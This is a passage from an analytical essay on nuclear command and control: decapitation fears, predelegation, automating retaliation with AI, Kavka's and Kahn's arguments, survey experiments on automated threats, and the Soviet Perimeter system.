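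Schelling argued that the prospect of retaliation deters an enemy, but the prospect of being hit first does not, and may persuade it to attack quickly. Weapons that are good at killing leaders therefore make an enemy more afraid to wait. *Nuclear Strategy and Targeting Doctrine* (1999), a chapter in a Brookings volume on deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, recommends targeting leaders last, if at all. The usual defence of targeting them is that they will be more reluctant to order an attack if they expect to die for it. The chapter's objection is that leaders who fear for their lives may launch in the mistaken belief that they are under attack, or hand launch authority to junior officers. Killing them would also remove the people who could order a ceasefire.

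### Launching early or delegating

The side with the exposed controller may not be the one that strikes first. Its own F depends on the enemy's command system, and if that system has three well-hidden routes, a first strike would be close to suicide. The exposed side can instead launch on warning, so that the order goes out before the controller dies, or predelegate, giving the order conditionally in advance. Analysts describe the pressure on such a state as "use them or lose them", although here the state may lose only the ability to give the order while all its weapons remain intact.

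Steinbruner described how this pressure changes a nuclear force as a crisis deepens. In peacetime the main aim is negative control. A force that kept all its peacetime restrictions in a severe crisis would risk defeat through the destruction of its central command, so the balance shifts towards positive control. Commanders plan parts of this shift beforehand through formal alert procedures. Other parts depend on how thousands of people act in their own circumstances, and Steinbruner thought nobody could know the full effects in advance.

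Launch on warning keeps the decision with the original controller, but risks starting a war over a false alarm. Schelling compared spending on warning with spending on forces that can survive an attack without it. Either can preserve the ability to retaliate, but he thought survivable forces also let their owner wait for better evidence. He reasoned that an enemy that knows this has less reason to fear a hasty attack, so it can wait too. He used the same reasoning to defend keeping some bombers in the air, which might cause more accidents but could still make an accidental war less likely.

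Predelegation gives people more time by giving more of them the power to launch. The main American example is the authority that senior commanders held from 1957 under President Eisenhower, when Soviet long-range missiles were about to cut the warning of an attack from hours to minutes. Edelman finds that the Soviet satellite Sputnik and the missiles that followed caused the first serious American worry about decapitation. He also finds that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, considered whether a Soviet strike could kill America's top leaders and prevent an effective response.

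Under Eisenhower's arrangement, killing the president would not have stopped an order to retaliate, because his death was one of the events that allowed others to give it. The first premise of the decapitation argument was therefore false. But the arrangement was secret, so while it could make retaliation more likely, it could do little to convince Soviet planners that decapitation would fail unless they guessed it existed.

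Predelegation also increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war after mistaking a broken line for an attack. It was in force during both the relay failure of November 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis a year later, though no one used the authority in either case. Washington made extraordinary efforts to keep control during the missile crisis, but important military actions still escaped it. Steinbruner recounts that the US Navy hunted Soviet submarines on a large scale under its own rules, without the advance knowledge of the committee trying to manage the crisis, and that an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace.

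The Soviet Union built Perimeter partly in response to the fear of decapitation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the wider argument for automating retaliation so that a country can still strike back after losing its command system. The United States has also tried threats, and its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy, said it would consider using nuclear weapons if an adversary attacked its command and control. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, called this the wrong solution to the right problem.

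Precautions can look like preparations for war. Press's examples are moving missiles out of their bases and switching on wartime communications, either of which an opponent could read as a sign of imminent attack. Ending the alert is also hard. Schelling observed that when both sides are ready to fire, the first to relax gives the other a good opportunity to attack, so they would need some way to stand down together.

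### A controller that can be in twenty places

Unlike a human leader, software can run in many places at once. Suppose a state gave a machine the sole power to order retaliation and kept twenty copies of it in bunkers, trucks and aircraft. If a first strike destroyed each copy with an independent probability of 0.5, the probability of losing all twenty would be about one in a million. The second premise, that an enemy can find and disable the controller, would then be false for attacks with bombs.

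The copies would be in different places but would share a single judgement, like the three identical models in the earlier example. An attacker could ignore the bunkers and attack what the copies have in common, such as their code, training data, updates or the keys that authenticate their orders. If the attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw that disables every copy, retaliation has at least a 5 percent chance of failing. That risk is about fifty thousand times the risk from bombs, and adding another hundred copies would not reduce it.

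Under human command, missiles on trucks spread across a thousand miles of forest can still depend on one person's order to launch. Press notes that dispersing missiles does not protect them from an attack on the leadership unless people below the top leaders can also launch them.

The machine's designers would have to decide what a copy should do after losing contact with the others. If any surviving copy can launch alone, a network failure could trigger a launch just as the destruction of the other nineteen could. Eisenhower faced the same problem with commanders instead of software. If a copy needs agreement from several others, an attacker can try to cut the links between them, so there are again physical targets to attack.

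An attack on software would affect crisis stability in two opposing ways. Missile-warning sensors would not detect it, so the defender might learn of it only when its weapons failed to fire, and that possibility might make the defender more nervous in every crisis. But the attacker could not fully test a hidden flaw on the live system without risking its discovery. It would have to stake its cities on an attack it had never tried, which should raise its estimate of F.

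### Whether AI makes the targets easier to find

AI could also help an attacker find the weapons and command posts that a state relies on to survive. The evidence is best for submarines. The Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) describes a study from the university which predicted that missile submarines' advantages in deterring an attack were "likely to evaporate" over the following thirty years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, lists a "transparent ocean" among the breakthroughs that could upset the nuclear balance. An article from City St George's describes how this might work by the 2030s. Ships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels would combine their signals to locate a submarine, underwater drones would patrol near the shore, and fibre-optic cables on the seabed would serve as microphones.

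In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only using AI to help process the output of passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes, would improve detection. Sanchez considers this an incremental gain and thinks a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades is highly unlikely. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise finds that, for now, physics keeps submarines hard to detect.

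Sanchez's study deserves more weight than the forecasts because it assesses the individual technologies that a transparent ocean would require, though it can't rule out a detection method that nobody has invented yet. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the prospects for a disarming strike by the mid-2030s. Even then, the attacker would have to find nearly every submarine at about the same time. To have a 90 percent chance of sinking all ten in the earlier example, it would need about a 99 percent chance of sinking each one. Submarines in port are already easy to find. *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Navy is looking for better ways to protect its missile submarines and their shore bases from drones and anti-tank rockets.

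Missiles on trucks are probably in more danger. In 2019, Press described how satellites, drones and ground sensors were providing more continuous and detailed surveillance, while AI helped sort the data and identify targets. He still considered finding mobile forces a major challenge. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a set of expert essays, warns that such sensors and AI, together with precise conventional weapons, may let an attacker put mobile nuclear forces at risk without using a nuclear weapon first.

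AI adds little to the danger for fixed command bunkers, because adversaries often know where they are. Mobile command posts face the same sensors as mobile missiles, and there are fewer posts to find. Press thinks the richest nuclear powers can make theirs very secure, but that poorer states will struggle. If Sanchez is right about submarines, better sensors could therefore let an attacker destroy a state's command system even though its weapons survive. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) makes the related argument that weaknesses in command and control undermine many strategists' assumption that a secure second strike is easy to obtain.

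Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the mere impression that an adversary can locate a state's nuclear weapons, even if none can yet do so, could undermine deterrence and push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment say in a podcast interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, that deterrence will probably survive AI, but that AI could still encourage arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times.

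Some of this fear is already visible in China. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times correspondent's review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Chinese military researchers worry that AI will help US forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two of them, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a rival's prediction, and in Blair's timeline the president's briefing alone takes about a minute. But China has been dispersing its forces to protect them. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine.

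## The case for retaliation that no one can stop

A command system that survives a first strike can carry an order to retaliate, but someone still has to be willing to give it. By then deterrence has failed, and retaliating would kill millions of people in the attacking country without saving anyone at home. A leader who looked only at the consequences might not give the order, and an attacker who expects this has less to fear. Strategists call this the credibility problem.

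Automatic retaliation is one proposed solution. The weapons launch when preset conditions occur, without a new human decision, so the threat does not depend on anyone's willingness to carry it out after the damage is done. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, described the most extreme version in 1960 and rejected it, but he took the problem seriously. In an extract from one of his books, collected in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), he remarks that a president who calmed down enough to think would see that nothing could undo the damage, and might then find revenge less sensible than salvaging what was left.

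### How much doubt deterrence can survive

How much this matters depends on how likely retaliation must be to deter an attack. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if the victim does not retaliate, loses 100 if it does, and gets 0 from peace. If q is the probability of retaliation, the expected value of attacking is 10(1 − q) − 100q, which is negative whenever q is above 10/110, or about 0.09. An attacker who sees even a one in ten chance that the victim's leader will retaliate, out of anger or duty, therefore does better not to attack.

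The probability of retaliation is the chance that an order can get through multiplied by the chance that the controller would give it. The state with one exposed route in the earlier example had a 0.1 chance of getting an order out after a first strike. A leader certain to retaliate would barely deter this attacker, and a leader who was as likely as not to retaliate would not, because the probability of retaliation would be only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With three hidden routes, the second leader would retaliate with a probability of about 0.49, five times what deterrence requires. A state with a secure command system therefore gains little by taking away its leader's discretion. A state with a weak command system would be most tempted to do so, but better-hidden routes would help it too.

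John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, was much less confident in deterrence. According to *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014), he saw the confrontation with the Soviet Union as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does. He concluded that the United States should attack at once. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both considered a preventive war, but neither was prepared to approve an unprovoked nuclear attack.

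Field, an economist, infers that deterrence works only because people are not purely rational and selfish, and do not expect their opponents to be. The calculation above requires less, because even a perfectly selfish attacker will hold back if it suspects that its victim might take revenge. Kahn similarly wrote that an enemy could never be certain the United States would not use its weapons by accident, irresponsibly or in desperation.

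### An intention that a good person could not form

The credibility problem also has a moral version, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka set out in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He defined a "Special Deterrent Situation" by four conditions, all of which the defender reasonably and correctly believes to hold:

1. To prevent a terrible and unjust attack, the defender will probably have to intend to harm innocent people if the attack comes.
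2. That intention would very probably prevent the attack.
3. The attack and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the attack or less.
4. If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka argued that in this situation it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out, because the intention will probably prevent a catastrophe, and if it does, nobody is harmed. But most people, and most moral philosophers since Abelard, have assumed that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong.

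Kavka then argued that a rational and moral leader could not form the intention to retaliate. Intending to do something means being disposed to do it because of the reasons in its favour, and this leader knows that the reasons against retaliating are conclusive. Resolving or promising to retaliate does not change those reasons. Kavka called such a person "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". The leader might even have a duty to become worse, for example by undergoing re-education that would leave him caring more about retribution than about innocent lives.

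Bluffing would be easier, and Kavka accepted that it is usually promising and that Special Deterrent Situations are therefore rare. But his imaginary nuclear power fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. It could instead hand control of the weapons to what he called a retaliation-agent, which might be a person known to be eager to punish the attack or a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. A leader who uses a machine does not have to become vengeful.

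Philosophers disagreed about whether it would be wrong or irrational for the leader to carry out the threat. David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to act on it. David Lewis replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that forming an intention and acting on it are separate acts at different times, so one can be right and the other wrong. Brams and Kilgour, who applied game theory to deterrence, thought Gauthier's reasoning made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed that the threat would be carried out. The answer also depends on what counts as rational. If rationality means only serving one's own ends well, a leader who wants revenge badly enough can retaliate rationally. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* mentions a stricter view, on which no rational person could have senseless revenge as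 an end.

Lewis noted that the paradox does not arise if retaliation is automatic or if the defender leaves the enemy uncertain about what would happen. He thought the paradoxical case was "completely bogus" as a description of American nuclear deterrence, and that discussing it in public policy only did harm.

Automation removes the paradox because the only human act left is switching the machine on. Kavka distinguished two kinds of risk. A driver who speeds a sick passenger to hospital deliberately takes a risk of killing someone, while a mild young man who joins a violent gang takes a risk that he will later kill deliberately. A leader who intends to retaliate is like the young man, and one who switches on a machine is more like the driver. But the retaliation would kill people either way, so the leader still has to justify the risk.

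In his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka revised the third condition to account for probabilities as well as amounts of harm. The same test applies to a machine. Suppose that an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. Under human control, the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, and the leader would retaliate half the time. The expected toll is 0.001 × 150 million, or 150,000 deaths a year. If a machine halves the chance of an attack but always retaliates, the expected toll falls to 0.0005 × 200 million, or 100,000 deaths a year.

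The machine therefore saves an average of 50,000 lives a year, before counting its mistakes. If the other side retaliates after a mistaken launch, that also leads to 200 million deaths. One extra mistaken launch every 4,000 years would cancel the benefit. The inputs are invented, but the comparison shows how reliable a machine would have to be even if it deterred attacks very well.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

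Schelling argued that people can make a threat credible by giving up their freedom not to carry it out. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

Slantchev (2014) works through a crisis of this kind in the university lecture notes *National Security Strategy*. Two states can each escalate or back down. If both back down, each gets a payoff of 0. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both escalate, each gets −5.

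When neither state can commit itself, there is an equilibrium in which each escalates with a probability of 0.2. Against such an opponent, a state that escalates has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5), or −0.2. Backing down gives it 0.2 × (−1), which is also −0.2, so it has no reason to prefer either. Both states escalate together 4 percent of the time. If one state removes its own option of backing down before the other moves, the other gets −1 by backing down or −5 by escalating. It therefore backs down, and the committed state gets 1 instead of −0.2.

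Slantchev stresses that a commitment must be visible to the other side and impossible for its maker to reverse. Automatic retaliation is the extreme case. A government can also delegate the decision to someone less tempted to back down. During the Cold War there were serious proposals to give West Germany direct control of NATO nuclear weapons, on the grounds that Germans would be more willing than Americans to use them against an invading army. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev merely claimed to be committed, telling the Americans that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin.

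A threat can also work without a full commitment. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely, such as putting forces on high alert. If the opponent would lose 2 units by giving way and 100 in a war, it should give way once the risk of war exceeds 2 percent. Kahn thought a small risk of utter destruction might deter a nation better than the certainty of lesser damage.

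Most of these methods still require somebody to decide to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that opponents may therefore go on doubting the threat. Whether a launch would be suicidal does not affect what a computer does unless its programmers have taken that into account, so Schwartz and Horowitz expected automated threats to be more believable. They acknowledge that leaders still have to build the system, switch it on and refrain from overriding it. Automation therefore moves the human decision to an earlier date.

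### Kahn's three machines

Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. He also imagined three devices that took the logic of deterrence to its limit. They come from *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which Air Force Magazine excerpted in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*.

Kahn's Doomsday Machine would destroy all human life. He supposed that it might cost $10 billion and sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the country, the computer would set off the machine. A Soviet leader who ordered an attack would be killing himself and everyone he ruled.

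The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine would extend the threat to lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union was forbidden to do, and a computer monitoring world affairs would destroy the world in response to any violation.

If one country attacked the other, the Homicide Pact Machine would automatically ensure that both were destroyed, each by the other. Of the three machines, it is the closest to an ordinary nuclear arsenal under automatic control. Kahn thought it had many of the Doomsday Machine's drawbacks in a milder form. Its main advantage was that its owners would not be killed by their own equipment, a distinction he said mattered more to practical men than to intellectuals.

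The Doomsday Machine does extremely well on the first three items on Kahn's list. Everyone would fear it, no shelter would help, and an enemy could understand the threat immediately. Kahn called it the seemingly "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack, apart from problems such as coding errors. That exception is serious because a single coding error could kill everyone.

His main objection was that the machine was not controllable enough. Deterrence might still fail, and then the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Nobody could intervene or make a final decision. The machine would respond the same way even if an enemy commander had attacked without authority or the attack had been limited to a few military bases.

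Kahn also rejected a machine with no computer, under reliable human control. He doubted that the United States or NATO, and possibly even the Soviet Union, would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals life-and-death power over the whole world. Human control answers the objection that nobody can stop an automated machine, but it leaves the power to start the machine with too few people, which would be a problem even if they never made a mistake.

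Kahn expected the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine to start a race. The Soviet Union would rush to build its own, and each government would try to publish its criminal code first. The codes would almost certainly be incompatible, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine. Building such a machine might provoke an opponent more than anything short of an attack, and it would provoke some people even more than an attack would.

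Kahn also saw a difficulty in threatening all-out war over minor provocations, which were almost bound to happen. Allies would find the threat too dangerous to live with if they believed it, and unreliable as protection if they did not. A machine that made the threat fully believable would solve only the second problem.

He was surprised by how completely people rejected the idea. He had worried that some colonel would draw up an official requirement for a Doomsday Machine, but he came to think that most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodation to the point of surrender, than build one. He also reported that most people, given a choice between an invulnerable system with a 1 percent risk of accidental war and an accident-proof system that a clever attack could defeat, chose the accident-proof one.

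Daniel Ellsberg, who later wrote *The Doomsday Machine*, recalled that in 1961 Kahn was sure neither superpower had built a doomsday machine or ever would. Apart from morality and politics, Kahn's main reason was that both were status quo powers with a great deal to lose. This argument is weaker for other states. Kahn expected that some future power would be rich and technically competent, yet desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything. The argument also did not rule out less extreme machines, such as the Soviet Union's later Perimeter system.

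### The Estonia experiments

No state has tried to coerce another with a fully automatic nuclear threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments to find out how people might respond. They registered their hypotheses in advance and questioned two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament (MPs).

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, which its NATO allies have promised to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

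In one version of the scenario, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed his order to the military. In the other, Putin has announced that Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. A computer would make the final decision, and the agencies have confirmed that the system is on.

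Respondents estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, which measures the threat's credibility. They also said how strongly they would support or oppose British participation in crossing it, which measures how well the threat works.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK adults | About 1,060 UK adults | 117 MPs |
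| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | 12.3 points higher under automation | Higher under automation | About 39 percent in both versions |
| Support for crossing the red line | Lower under automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower under automation |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher under automation | Higher under automation | No significant difference |

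In Study 1, automating the threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also raised the share of respondents who strongly opposed crossing the red line to 20 percent, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin kept control. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it, depending on the version.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening, and so to increase support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament. They found no significant effect on any of these. They suggest that a Russian nuclear threat of any kind had already pushed most answers close to the end of the scale. If they are right, automation would add little to the hostility a state provokes by making a nuclear threat.

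Study 2 tested whether strong wording had driven the results. Because a real system might have an override, Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, along with the matching sentence about Putin. Automation still made the threat more credible. Its effect on support for crossing the red line was in the expected direction but no longer statistically significant, which leaves the size of that effect uncertain but is not evidence that there is none.

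The MPs responded differently. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, although they thought Russia was equally likely to use nuclear weapons either way and an accidental launch was no more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when facing an unfamiliar machine that nobody can bargain with, and backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down.

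Nine points among 117 MPs is a net shift of only ten or eleven people. Because the sample was small, each MP saw both versions in random order, while members of the public saw only one. Showing both versions makes a small sample more informative, but it also lets respondents see what the researchers are comparing. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this rarely distorts the results.

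The two threats also have different triggers. The automated system reacts to any NATO missile launch it detects, or merely to the deployment of strike aircraft, while the basic threat concerns the use of such missiles and aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Some respondents may have seen a lower threshold for war in the automated threat, as well as a different controller. An experiment with the same trigger in both threats would separate these two effects.

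The scenario also concerns first use of nuclear weapons to protect a conquest, not retaliation for a nuclear attack on one's own country. People already find the threat of such retaliation much easier to believe, so there is less doubt for automation to remove. These effects may therefore overstate its value to a state that only wants to deter an attack on itself. Schwartz and Horowitz think leaders who fear decapitation might still see a benefit in automation.

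### Proving that the machine exists

Respondents in all three studies were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A real government would have to decide whether to believe the threat, and it would need evidence that the machine existed, that it was on, and that nobody could turn it off in time.

In a follow-up article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz explain why this would be hard. States are very unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Leaders also dislike giving up control of important decisions, so a claim that they have done so is hard to believe. And if automated threats work, governments have a reason to bluff, since claiming to have such a system would bring the benefits without the risk of an accident.

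Even full access to the code would not prove that no one could stop the retaliation, since inspectors could not easily confirm that the same code was running in every bunker. A public test could show that a computer can launch a missile, but not that officials have no way to stop it. A secret off switch would let the state making the threat appear committed while keeping a way out. That would be very valuable to the state, so its opponents would expect one to exist.

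Some claims to have automated retaliation would be easier to believe than others. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state losing a war might seem desperate enough to automate, and that a dictator who distrusted the army might prefer a machine to his generals. Leaders stake their reputation on a system when they announce it publicly, and spies or intercepted messages may support or undermine the claim. Recent progress in AI also makes it more plausible that such a system could be built. The remaining doubt is mostly about whether a government would give up its power to veto a launch.

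However, an opponent may back down without being certain that the other side cannot. In Slantchev's game, a state should back down once it thinks the other is more than 20 percent likely to escalate, so believing there is a 25 percent chance that the other side cannot back down is enough. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly argue that a reasonable suspicion of automation could make a government more willing to give way. But this also strengthens the case for bluffing, because a government has little reason to accept the dangers of a real machine if a claim that is probably false works as well as a proven one.

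Keeping a real machine secret is worse. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday device but does not tell the Americans about it. Suppose one state in the same game secretly makes itself unable to back down. The other, not knowing this, still escalates 20 percent of the time. The committed state's expected result is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5), or −0.2, the same as without the machine. But the chance that both states escalate rises from 4 percent to 20 percent, which makes disaster five times as likely.

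A government may have other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting the machine from sabotage or ensuring revenge. But the machine deters an enemy only if the enemy at least suspects that it exists. Slantchev warns that disbelief has the same effect as ignorance. If the constraint is real and the other side dismisses it as a bluff, the two sides can end up in a war that both were trying to avoid.

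### Aggressors and rival machines

Commitment favours whichever side, attacker or defender, commits first and leaves the other to take the last step towards war. In the Estonia scenario, Russia seizes territory and switches on its system, so NATO has to choose between accepting the conquest and triggering a nuclear attack. If NATO had made an equally firm and visible commitment beforehand, Russia would have had to decide whether to take the last step.

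A fixed trigger also lets an opponent work out which attacks will go unanswered. Slantchev describes "salami tactics", in which an aggressor takes a series of steps, each too small to provoke the threatened response. A machine that reacts to five nuclear explosions does not deter an attack with four. Its designers could lower the threshold to one, but then a single accidental explosion would set it off. They could instead let the machine judge whether a series of small moves amounted to an attack, but then its owner's enemies, and perhaps its owner, would no longer know what would set it off. A human leader can keep the threshold vague and still decide, once the facts are known, that a particular incident does not justify a war.

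In Slantchev's game, if both sides commit, each gets −5, the worst possible payoff. This can happen even if neither side wants it. Suppose NATO had automated a conventional missile strike on any Russian force that entered Estonia, and Russia had automated a nuclear response to NATO missiles. Each government might have expected its own system to deter the other, but Russian troops crossing the border would start a sequence that neither government could stop. If each side knew that committing first would force the other to give way, both would also have a reason to switch on their systems before they had finished testing them.

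Rival states' machines could start a war even if the states had no dispute. If one machine launched by mistake, the explosions would trigger the other's retaliation. If each machine launched by mistake once every 4,000 years, the two together would start a war about once every 2,000 years. Each state's safety would depend as much on its enemy's sensors and software as on its own.

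## Automatic retaliation systems built or proposed

The Soviet Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, is the closest any state is publicly known to have come to automatic retaliation. It went on combat duty in 1985. It was much more limited than the machines Kahn imagined, since Soviet leaders kept it switched off in peacetime and, by most accounts, a few officers still had to act before it could launch anything.

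The Soviet leadership wanted an automatic retaliation system because they feared decapitation. David Hoffman, a former Moscow bureau chief of the Washington Post who wrote the history *The Dead Hand*, described the reasons for this fear in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that put the Soviet leadership among the targets of US nuclear weapons, and Pentagon officials deliberately leaked that part. NATO was also preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin thought could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

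### How Perimeter worked

The best-known early description comes from *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), which draws on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and with US officials who confirmed key details. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, would send part of the unlock codes to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. It otherwise kept these codes to itself so that nobody lower down could launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book edited by the Russian arms analyst Pavel Podvig, adds that the supreme commander had to authorise this kind of retaliation beforehand.

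Once switched on, Perimeter monitored sensors for the light, radiation, blast and ground shock of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. It also checked whether its lines to the General Staff still worked. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system in its final phase, told Wired magazine that if the lines worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further sign of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that someone was still alive to give orders.

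If the sensors registered explosions and the lines were dead, control passed to the bunker. According to Hoffman, three or four duty officers were stationed there, inside a concrete globe deep underground. A buried low-frequency antenna would then send the launch order, with unlock codes, to command rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead, and were based in silos and on trucks. They would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the order, and the missiles below could launch without any action by their own crews.

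The Soviets tested their Perimeter system on 13 November 1984. One missile relayed a launch order to a second, which left its silo in Kazakhstan 40 minutes after the first was fired and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. US intelligence tracked both missiles, but the launches looked routine. The test showed that the relay worked, but nobody could rehearse how the sensors or the officers would respond to a real nuclear attack.

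### Whether a person takes the last step

The accounts differ most on what happens after the sensors have registered explosions and communication lines have gone dead. The table includes the account of Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired Russian colonel. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* summarises his newspaper article.

| Account | The last step |
|---|---|
| Blair, 1993 | Equipment forms and sends the order; a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" |
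| Hoffman, 2009 | Three or four officers go through a checklist and may then launch |
| Yarynich, in Wired | Launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker |
| Podvig's book | Someone at a central or reserve command centre orders the launch |
| Timoshenko | The system assesses the situation and decides by itself |

The original Soviet plan was for a fully automatic system that would have launched the rockets unless someone sent a stop order within a set time. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that the Soviets rejected this plan because they might have been unable to stop the countdown. According to a review of Hoffman's book in Kirkus Reviews, the plan was attractive because some Soviet commanders worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience.

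Three of the accounts in the table describe a system that requires a human decision, but they are not independent. Yarynich was a source for Hoffman, and Podvig's book relies on publications by Yarynich and Blair. Better corroboration comes from interviews that former Soviet officials gave to an American defence contractor in the early 1990s. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff, said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and found it too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, said the system was operational but not completely automatic. But Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said it would launch everything automatically. Another interviewee, Viktor Surikov, recalled that Korobushin had advised against building the automatic version.

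On balance, the testimony therefore supports the view that a launch required a human decision, and Blair's account is closer to this view than it seems. He called the system "semi-automatic" in 2007, though Blair (2014) again said that it "automated retaliation". If the launch could not proceed without the mechanical work of the small team he describes, the team could stop it by refusing, whether or not the designers meant them to have a choice. But if they finished that work before the sensors registered anything, refusing later would have made no difference.

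### A reason to wait, and a smaller group to decide

Perimeter gave a Soviet leader an alternative to launching on warning. For example, a leader might have ten minutes to decide and think a warning is 20 percent likely to be real. Launching at once would carry an 80 percent chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, while waiting would carry a 20 percent chance of dying in an unanswered attack. If Perimeter would retaliate successfully four times in five, switching it on and waiting would cut the chance of an unanswered attack to 4 percent, and a false warning would do no harm unless the system also failed. Yarynich saw this as one of its main benefits, since leaders who were sure of retaliation would have less reason to act on unverified information.

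The two automatic checks were less independent than they look, because one nuclear explosion near Moscow could both set off the sensors and cut the lines. The explosion could have been a Soviet warhead exploding by accident, or a limited attack by someone other than the United States. The officers would have known that both conditions were met but not who was responsible, and the response Blair describes was a massive salvo. RAND analysts treat a false indication of attack from the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear war.

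Perimeter also reduced the number of people who could refuse to launch. An ordinary launch requires the crews at each missile site to act, but Perimeter's command rockets bypassed them. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, notes that the decision would fall to a "lowly bunker officer", many ranks below Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be false. Whether the bunker was a single point of control depended on what else survived. The Soviet Union also planned reserve command centres on aircraft, on trains and under a mountain, and while any of these could still send a launch order, the officers in the bunker could not block retaliation alone.

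Blair compared Perimeter to the advance authority that American commanders held for similar conditions. He thought the Soviets built a machine because giving generals such authority was "anathema" in a system of top-down control. But if Hoffman is right, Perimeter was also a form of predelegation, because it gave the authority to a few junior officers, though only after the leadership had switched Perimeter on.

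The Soviet Union kept all this secret, so the system could do little to deter an attack. Yarynich thought his government should have told the Americans about it. Hoffman guesses that the government feared they would then target the system. Secrecy did not affect the other benefit, because a Soviet leader who knew about Perimeter could risk waiting even if Washington did not know about it.

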